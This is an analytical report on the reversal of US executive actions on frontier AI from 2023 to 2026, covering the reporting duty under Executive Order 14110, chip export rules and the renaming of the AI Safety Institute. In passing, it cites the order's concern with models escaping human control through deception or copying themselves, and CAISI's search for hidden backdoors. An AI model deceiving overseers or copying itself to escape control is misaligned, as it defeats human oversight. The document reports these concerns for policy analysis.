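# The reversal of US executive actions on frontier AI in 2025, and what it shows about durable control

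## Orders, rules, licences, laws and contracts: who can make and undo each

Under President Joe Biden, the United States government controlled the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two main ways. Developers had to report very large training runs to the government, and exporters needed licences for the chips used in them. President Donald Trump ended the reporting duty on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, two days before companies had to begin complying. Between April 2025 and January 2026 the administration also changed its position several times on which chips American companies could sell to China. Some controls later came back. In November 2026, in the same document that formally repealed the worldwide rule, the department began to restrict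 Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad.

These measures took the form of an executive order, published rules, letters to individual companies, and licensing decisions. The legal form of each measure largely determined who could end it and how fast.

### Models, chips and a change of vocabulary

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order that Biden signed six days before leaving office, defines frontier AI training as developing a model whose performance or use of computing resources approximately matches or surpasses the state of the art at the time. It also defines model weights as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's outputs. Because the state of the art changes every few months, officials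 who want a fixed threshold often count computation instead. They measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals.

Export rules measure hardware by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the November 2026 rule as 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. A data centre's chips need a licence if it provides more computing than that to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

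On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord. Agencies took up the term quickly. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) highlighted a notice of 19 November on "generative super intelligence" in agency hearings, with a footnote explaining the phrase.

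The new name covers the same technology. According to the law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), SI includes the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. "SI chips" in a Commerce Department notice are therefore AI chips, whether or not the systems they run outperform people. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old word. Trump could change the vocabulary of his own agencies by executive order, but only Congress can change the statutes, so he told his science adviser to draft language for it.

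### What a president can do alone

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021) explains that the power is nonetheless an accepted part of the office, and that legal effects vary from order to order. A president can usually instruct federal employees as their superior. But in 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. To put a duty on private companies, a president therefore generally needs a statute that grants the power. An order based on such a statute has the force of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*.

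The controls on frontier AI rested on two statutes. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known provisions let the government require a factory to fill government orders before those of other customers, but it also allows the president to demand information from industry. The Biden administration used that power to require reports from AI developers. Most of the DPA expires unless Congress keeps extending it.

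The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) has no such date. It is the main source of power for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules and grants licences. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. BIS may also change its rules without asking the public first. The government can use ECRA to forbid a sale, whereas it used the DPA to ask AI companies for information.

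### The instruments

An executive order is a written directive from the president. The White House budget office circulates a draft and collects comments from agencies, under a procedure that President John F. Kennedy set by executive order. Only the president's signature is essential, however, and a later president can revoke the order by signing another. Congress can override an order by statute if it rests on powers that Congress granted. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes orders as among the most expedient tools available to a new president, which also makes them vulnerable when the administration changes. In 2008 a counsellor to President George W. Bush, quoted elsewhere by the Congressional Research Service, said that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" one of Bush's orders.

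An order often directs an agency to write a rule, which then has to be ended separately from the order. The agency usually starts by publishing a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and inviting comments. Nobody has to obey a proposed rule, so the agency can withdraw it by notice or never finish it. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to put the reporting duty on a regular schedule, but had not made it final when Trump took office.

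An interim final rule takes legal effect at once, and the agency reads the comments afterwards. Bureaucracy Times calls this a shortcut that agencies usually reserve for cases where waiting would cause harm. Interim final rules are common in export control because ECRA exempts BIS from the ordinary procedure. The chip rule of October 2023, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (the worldwide licensing rule) and the November 2026 rule were all interim final rules.

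A rule can take legal effect before companies have to comply with it. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, but exporters did not have to follow most of it until 15 May, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. They had until a year after publication to comply with the rest. Such a delay gives companies time to prepare, and an incoming administration time to drop the rule before businesses have reorganised around it.

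To end a rule for good, the agency has to publish another rule that removes the text from the Code of Federal Regulations. If the new rule is significant, it first goes to the White House for review, where it can stall. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a rule for review on 26 February 2026, under a plan to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, and had withdrawn it by mid-March. Congress can also strike down a rule by joint resolution, with the president's signature or over a veto.

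A licence permits a particular exporter to send specified goods to a specified recipient. BIS decides each application under a published review policy, which may be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval or case-by-case review. It can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and it can change the outcome for future applicants just by deciding their applications differently.

The is-informed letter is the quickest of the instruments covered here to make and to undo. BIS uses it to tell a named company that a certain export now needs a licence. The letter binds the company on receipt, and the public may learn of it only if the company discloses it to investors. BIS can lift the requirement with a second letter. In late May 2025, Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, received a letter about sales to China, and in early July it received another cancelling the first.

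A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Ending a statute takes the same steps, unless it has an expiry date and Congress doesn't extend it.

A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and they can end it by agreement or under its terms. Federal contracts usually allow the government to terminate for its own convenience if it pays for work already done, but give the company no matching right.

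### Four events that go by the name of reversal

News reports and official statements use "rescinded" for several different events. The narrowest is revocation, in which a president cancels an earlier executive order by signing a new one. Trump did this to Executive Order 14110, the source of the reporting duty. Revoking an order does not cancel the rules and guidance that agencies issued under it. Each agency has to withdraw its own.

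Announced non-enforcement means an agency says publicly that it will not apply a rule that is still in the regulations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, on 13 May 2025 BIS promised a notice rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and a replacement "in the future". It also said it would tell its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. This gave companies immediate relief, but a year later the law firm Pillsbury was still warning clients that the rule remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. On that reading, a later administration might have pursued shipments that this one had decided to ignore.

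Formal rescission removes the rule's text. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), eighteen months after the announcement. In the meantime, the informal rollback left doubt about whether an older licence requirement, from 2023, still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that it did.

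The government can change how it decides licence applications while still requiring a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Shipping an H200 to China without a licence remained illegal, but exporters had a better chance of getting one.

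BIS can also suspend a rule for a fixed term by publishing a notice. It did so with its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which widened export restrictions to cover affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. The suspension began in November 2025. BIS has since extended it to 10 January 2027, when the rule will apply again unless BIS acts.

Each of these steps ends one use of a power but leaves the power itself in place. After Trump revoked Biden's order, the DPA still allowed a president to demand information from industry, and any successor could impose a new reporting duty by order. BIS showed this more clearly in November 2026, when it used its export powers to abolish one set of worldwide controls and create another in a single document. Only Congress can remove the power, by amending the statute or letting it expire.

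### Measuring durability

Durability is how well a control survives a change of mind in government. Its three measures are how long a reversal takes, whose consent it needs, and what it costs.

A control can stop working in practice before it is formally revoked, so how long it lasted depends on which date is used. Executive Order 14110 ended in both senses on the same day, after less than fifteen months. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted 118 days from publication to the announcement that it would not be enforced, and 22 months from publication to its formal rescission.

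Consent here means the number of people and bodies that must agree. An executive order needs only the president's agreement. An export rule formally needs only the agency's, though the agency may not be the one deciding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A statute also requires the agreement of both houses of Congress, and a contract requires that of the other party.

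Cost covers the legal work, any compensation, lawsuits, political damage and the uncertainty companies face while a rule is only partly undone. It is the hardest of the three to measure. It also corrects a weakness in counting days, since a control may last for years only because nobody in office wanted to end it. How long a control lasted is much better evidence of durability when somebody tried to end it and failed, or succeeded at a high cost.

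### Timeline, October 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | BIS publishes an interim final rule revising its 2022 chip controls |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, including the reporting duty |
| 17 November 2023 | The new chip licence requirements take effect |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes a proposed rule on regular reporting by AI developers |
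| 14 January 2025 | Biden signs Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on AI policy |
| April 2025 | The government requires licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
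| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says the government has promised licences for the H20; the White House releases its AI Action Plan |
| 30 September 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China |
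| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on a national AI policy framework |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes case-by-case review for H200-class chips |
| 26 February 2026 | BIS sends its "AI Action Plan Implementation" rule for White House review |
| 13 March 2026 | The White House review office announces that BIS has withdrawn that rule |
| 12 May 2026 | The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, finds that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule |
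| 31 May 2026 | BIS issues guidance that the 2023 licence requirement still applies |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14434, replacing "AI" with "SI" in federal documents |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS publishes the November 2026 rule and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

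## The duty to report frontier models and its end in January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register give instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require private companies to report on the most powerful AI models they were building and on the computing clusters large enough to train them. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and the section gave officials no power to stop one.

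### Who had to report, and what

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models". It defined them as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against such uses.

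The duty applied to any company that was developing such a model or had shown an intent to develop one, so it began before training did. The company had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how it protected them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, which is why the order covered physical security as well as cybersecurity.

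Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and to describe how they had responded. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. On this wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

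A separate duty covered hardware. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty also applied to data centre owners who trained no models.

All these reports went to the Commerce Department, which gave the work to BIS. The section also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models. In *House Document 118-75*, Biden told Congress that the cloud rules rested on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, whereas the duty on developers rested on the DPA.

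### The thresholds

The order told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. In the meantime, it set reporting thresholds based mainly on computation, which a developer can estimate before training, even though it cannot yet be sure what the model will be able to do. The Commerce Department later proposed changes but never finalized them, so the provisional thresholds applied for as long as the order did.

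The main reporting threshold was 10^26 operations. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching from one to the other.

A common approximation puts the computation for a training run at 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the short pieces of text from which a language model learns. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 15 trillion tokens of training text (1.5 × 10^13):

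6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25

That run falls 10 per cent below the limit. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the developer has to report. The same model reaches the limit at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The total depends on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. If the pair counted as one, the 20-trillion-token run would come to only 6 × 10^25. BIS's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), specified that it counts as two. The total also depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Many large models use only some of them, and the formula then counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that used a tenth of its parameters at a time would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations for 20 trillion tokens, far below the limit.

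For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the limit was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Such models are usually much smaller than general language models, so they would have fallen below the main limit. A biological model with 20 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would have crossed the lower limit, at 1.2 × 10^23.

Owners had to report a cluster if its machines stood in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take roughly 101,000 H100 chips, each performing about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at its theoretical peak, or in about a month at 40 per cent of peak, which is closer to what training runs achieve. A cluster a fifth of that size could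 do the same work in about five months at that rate, and its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

Biden imposed the duty on developers under section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from any person, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it to BIS.

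The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the power regularly. On one survey page, it tells companies in another industry that section 705 obliges them to answer. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, found that these surveys had mostly been one-time exercises that ended in a long written assessment. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. Biden's order was new in requiring reports that would continue indefinitely.

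BIS connected the reports with defence by arguing that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were developing such models, in case it needed to stimulate production, and whether the models were reliable enough for military products and secure against cyberattack. BIS also wanted to learn about dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry could prepare for enemies who used them. This last purpose is very different from the act's usual one of securing supplies.

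Critics thought the reporting scheme was too far removed from the purpose of the Defense Production Act. Mehra (2025) made this objection most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra argued that section 705 grants broad discretion, but only to collect information needed to carry out the act, which exists to ensure that goods and services critical to defence are available. Presidents had used the act for weapons during the Korean War and for ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, when supplies of physical goods were at risk. AI was not in short supply. Mehra concluded that officials wanted the reports mainly to help them design future regulation, which is not among the act's purposes.

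Mehra also thought the order might fail in court. Under the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to find that Congress has given the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless the statute is clear. In a case about an order by President Bill Clinton, a federal appeals court had also looked for a clear link between the order's requirements and the purposes of the statute it relied on.

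Some members of Congress shared the concern. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the DPA for wartime procurement. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), Raimondo answered by listing other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors. The foundation, a libertarian group that opposed the reporting duty, took her answer as a failure to defend the duty. Unease about section 705 was much older than AI regulation. Bullock quotes President George H. W. Bush, who complained when renewing the act in 1992 that collecting industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses.

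Bullock replies that nothing in the text of the DPA limits surveys to a single round, and that Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" to include energy, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have also used the DPA for purposes not directly related to defence production. The government relied on it to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001, and to stop Chinese companies from buying into American chip makers. Bullock argues that critics could reasonably call the reporting duty bad policy, but that it was much harder to show it was illegal.

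Bullock has the stronger argument on the wording of the statute. Part of Mehra's case also rests on the order's general statements of purpose, which mention discrimination, lost jobs and the labelling of AI-generated content. Section 4.2 instead covered stolen weights, biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are much easier to connect with national defence. Mehra also accepted that a president could probably make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The argument from the DPA's purpose is harder to dismiss, because a court that read the DPA as a law about supply might have upheld questions about production and security but not a permanent, open-ended inquiry into safety.

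No court had to rule on the reporting duty. The developers who had to report were best placed to sue, and the leading ones did not object to the principle. In its comment on the proposed rule, Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of four times, allow more time to answer questions, and handle the information securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI is available. Both companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

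### From a single survey to a proposed quarterly schedule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty. On 26 January, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models that might qualify. The same day, Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that Raimondo had said in a talk at Stanford University that the demands were coming. She described them loosely, saying companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" (quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*), although the order covered only the very largest models. *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, listed the DPA step among those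 the administration had completed by 29 January.

The survey collected information only once, but the order called for it "on an ongoing basis", so BIS proposed a regulation on 11 September 2024. In its press release, BIS said the government needed to know, among other things, that the models could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

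According to the notice in the Federal Register, companies would report by email every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each report would cover the past quarter and any qualifying plans for the next six months. A company that intended to start a large training run in August would therefore have to tell BIS by 15 April. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have another 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

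After its first report, a company with no further large runs or clusters would have had to confirm that in each of seven consecutive quarters. The rule would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres.

The proposal kept the main threshold but changed the others:

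| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster: location | One data centre | No such condition |
| Cluster: network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster: theoretical speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, excluding the gain from skipping zeros |
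| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |

BIS estimated that the reports would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to file, the most BIS expected, each would need about 330 hours, or two months' work for one person. The burden on a company was hard to predict, mainly because the questions were open-ended. The draft listed the same subjects as the order but added that the questions "may not be limited to" them. Bullock saw this flexibility as a strength, since officials could change what they asked as the technology changed.

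Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not finished the rule when Trump took office 101 days later. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the department's regulations on industrial surveys. On 20 July 2026, those regulations still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR's *Title 15*, the online edition. BIS does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal, and the proposal seems to have lapsed once the order behind it was revoked.

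If BIS had finalized the rule, it would probably have stayed in the regulations after 20 January until BIS removed it separately. BIS had cited the DPA and the 2012 delegation as authority for the rule, as well as Biden's order, and Trump's revocation of the order left the first two in place.

### What companies told the government

In about October 2024, the Department of Commerce said that developers had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. It did not say how many companies had reported or what the tests had found. Section 705 makes such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence, so outsiders cannot check how complete the reports were or whether officials acted on them.

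The thresholds were so high that the duty may have covered very little at first. In September 2024 BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded them, and added that the 10^26 limit was above "all or virtually all models in use". It cited a survey of large models by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into training. This is consistent with the department's later statement, because developers had to report plans for large runs well before the models were finished. Much of what BIS received was probably about future models.

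It is less certain whether any developer passed 10^26 before the revocation. The most likely candidate is Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, four weeks after the order ended. A training run of that size takes weeks or months even on an enormous cluster, so xAI must have done much of the work while the order was in force. If the run was going to exceed the limit, xAI had to report it at the planning stage. Neither xAI nor the government has made such a report public.

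In either case, the order ended just as developers were approaching its reporting threshold. The duty produced some reports about plans, tests and clusters in its first year. It ended before anyone could learn whether regular reports on a growing number of finished models would have helped the government notice a danger early.

### The revocation of 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office. Executive Order 14148, which the White House reprinted for Congress in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single list. Executive Order 14110 is 59th, between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The entry gives only the order's number, date and title.

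The revocation ended the instruction to the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from developers. Developers no longer had to tell the government about planned and current training, the ownership and protection of weights, or the results of red-team tests, and the duty to report large clusters ended too. The revocation also ended the reporting thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations, which had legal force only through the order, and BIS's mandate to put the survey on a regular schedule. The reporting duty had operated for six days less than a year, counting from the survey of January 2024.

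Less changed for cloud companies. The department had issued only a draft rule on foreign customers, in January 2024, so these companies did not yet have a reporting duty under the order. The revocation ended only Biden's instruction to write the rule. In March 2025 Trump informed Congress that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015, remained in effect, so the legal basis for a future rule on cloud companies survived. BIS also kept its power under section 705 to survey industry, because Trump's list did not include the 2012 order that had delegated it.

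Executive Order 14148 gives no AI-specific reason for revoking Biden's AI order. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and says that the previous administration had embedded "illegal, and radical practices" throughout the government. It also tells White House officials to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders. But the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying it hindered innovation, and Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days after the revocation, described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

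Mehra had made the economic case in more detail earlier that month, arguing that companies would have to hire specialists and build systems to prepare their disclosures, and might release products later as a result. Mehra argued that this would slow American developers in a race with China and so weaken the defence that the DPA was supposed to support, but acknowledged that specific cost figures were not readily available. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year is hard to reconcile with a serious delay, at least for companies that could afford to train at this scale. The order also did not require anyone to wait for approval before training or releasing a model. The stronger worry was that the reports could have supplied evidence for stricter rules later.

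The case for keeping the duty was that the government had no good substitute. Bullock had argued in October 2024 that under a voluntary promise, a company shares whatever it wants, whenever it wants. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have chosen the questions, and companies that did not answer could have faced civil and criminal penalties. BIS staff would also have learned over time which information was useful and how to interpret it, which is difficult to do for the first time in a crisis. This argument is persuasive about the value of the information but weaker on whether BIS would have used it well. Outsiders have little evidence to judge that by, because the year of answers was confidential.

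Bullock had expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration chose to scrap them. Bullock had added that Congress would ideally authorise such a system by law, but it had not done so by January 2025.

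## What outlived the order, and the testing scheme of June 2026

Agencies had spent almost fifteen months carrying out Executive Order 14110 by the time Trump revoked it. They had written guidance, appointed officials and opened a testing institute, and the revocation did not undo any of this work. Trump addressed the work three days later, on 23 January 2025, in Executive Order 14179.

### The review under Executive Order 14179

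The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the procedure in section 5. Trump's advisers on science and technology, on AI and crypto, and on national security had to review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify any actions that conflicted with the new policy. The head of each agency then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. An agency that could not finish at once had to grant every exemption its existing rules permitted in the meantime, so companies could get relief before the formal steps were complete.

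The new policy was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This is a very loose test, because an official could describe a government laboratory for testing AI models as either helping or hindering American dominance. The order also set no deadline for the review and did not require the reviewers to publish their findings, so anyone who wants to know what happened to a particular measure has to trace it separately. Only the budget office's memos on federal use of AI had a fixed date, 60 days from the order.

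### What ended and what officials rewrote

Developers' duty to report had already ended with the old order, but Biden's order on data centres, Executive Order 14141, lasted longer. It opened federal land to companies building AI data centres, on condition that they arranged clean power for them. Trump left it in place on his first day in office. The notes to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record that he revoked it on 23 July 2025, through section 4 of Executive Order 14318. It had lasted 190 days, all but six of them under Trump. The replacement still offers federal land for data centres and speeds up permits, but drops the clean-power condition.

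On 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, the budget office replaced two of its memos on AI. The first, M-24-10, had required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, list their AI systems publicly and apply minimum safeguards to systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The second, M-24-18, covered purchasing. Their replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, put more weight on rapid adoption and on buying American products. Agencies still needed a chief AI officer and a public list, and they still had to test systems before relying on them for important decisions about people. The office could not have dropped the subject, because laws that Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 require it to guide agencies on AI and require agencies to list their uses of it.

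Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI had a less definite end. Executive Order 14110 had called for it, but Trump did not include it in his first-day revocations. Instead, he told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's security memoranda. On 5 June 2026, Trump issued a new memorandum on the same subject, NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that NSPM-11 directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. The agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Biden's memorandum had also combined a push for faster adoption with conditions on reliability. Where the two memoranda conflict, officials have to follow the later one.

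### The AI Safety Institute under two new names

Two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to do testing and guidance work that Biden had assigned to NIST. After the revocation, staff had reason to expect the institute to close. But in late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement gave the institute a new name and largely the same responsibilities.

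On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which left out "safety". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He had described the service more warmly a week earlier. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him saying that companies want somewhere to have a model checked, and that "we're not going to regulate it".

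NIST (2025) told its staff that CAISI would stay within NIST and be the industry's main government contact for testing. Biden's security memorandum had given the old institute almost the same role. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a continuation of the core mission under a new name. That is right about testing, since CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and looks for dangerous abilities in their models, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But it also assesses rival countries' AI, looks for hidden backdoors in it, and argues against foreign regulation of American technology.

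The centre changed its name again after the September 2026 order on vocabulary. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has much the same wording as the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's position is weaker than this continuity suggests. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April it lost a new director within days of the appointment. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials said the government had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political appointees might soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought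 closeness to the president could bring it influence and money.

The centre still publishes methods, although the same report said that it had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. In October Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as the first from its partnership with the centre. On 24 November the centre released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example to plan an attack. NIST's list of AI news also includes new guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing. The members of Congress had asked instead about the centre's reports on how safely particular systems performed, which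 outsiders need to judge a release. NIST's list of model assessments for 2026 includes DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both Chinese.

### Guidance that stayed, and what the survivors share

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Congress asked for it in 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. NIST added a companion on generative AI under the order in July 2024. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the framework, but not to withdraw the framework itself.

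None of these surviving measures forces a private company to do anything. The memos bind federal agencies, companies can ignore the framework, and CAISI tests a model only if its developer agrees. The data-centre policy follows the same pattern, since Trump kept the offer of land and dropped a condition that companies had to meet.

A firmer legal basis only partly explains why some measures survived. Congress had required the budget memos and the NIST framework, but the Commerce Department set up CAISI on its own initiative, and the reporting duty ended despite having a statute behind it. Whether a measure burdened companies predicts its fate better than its legal basis does. But survival of this kind is weak evidence of durability, because the administration found uses for CAISI and the NIST framework and never tried to end either.

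### Why the administration returned to pre-release testing

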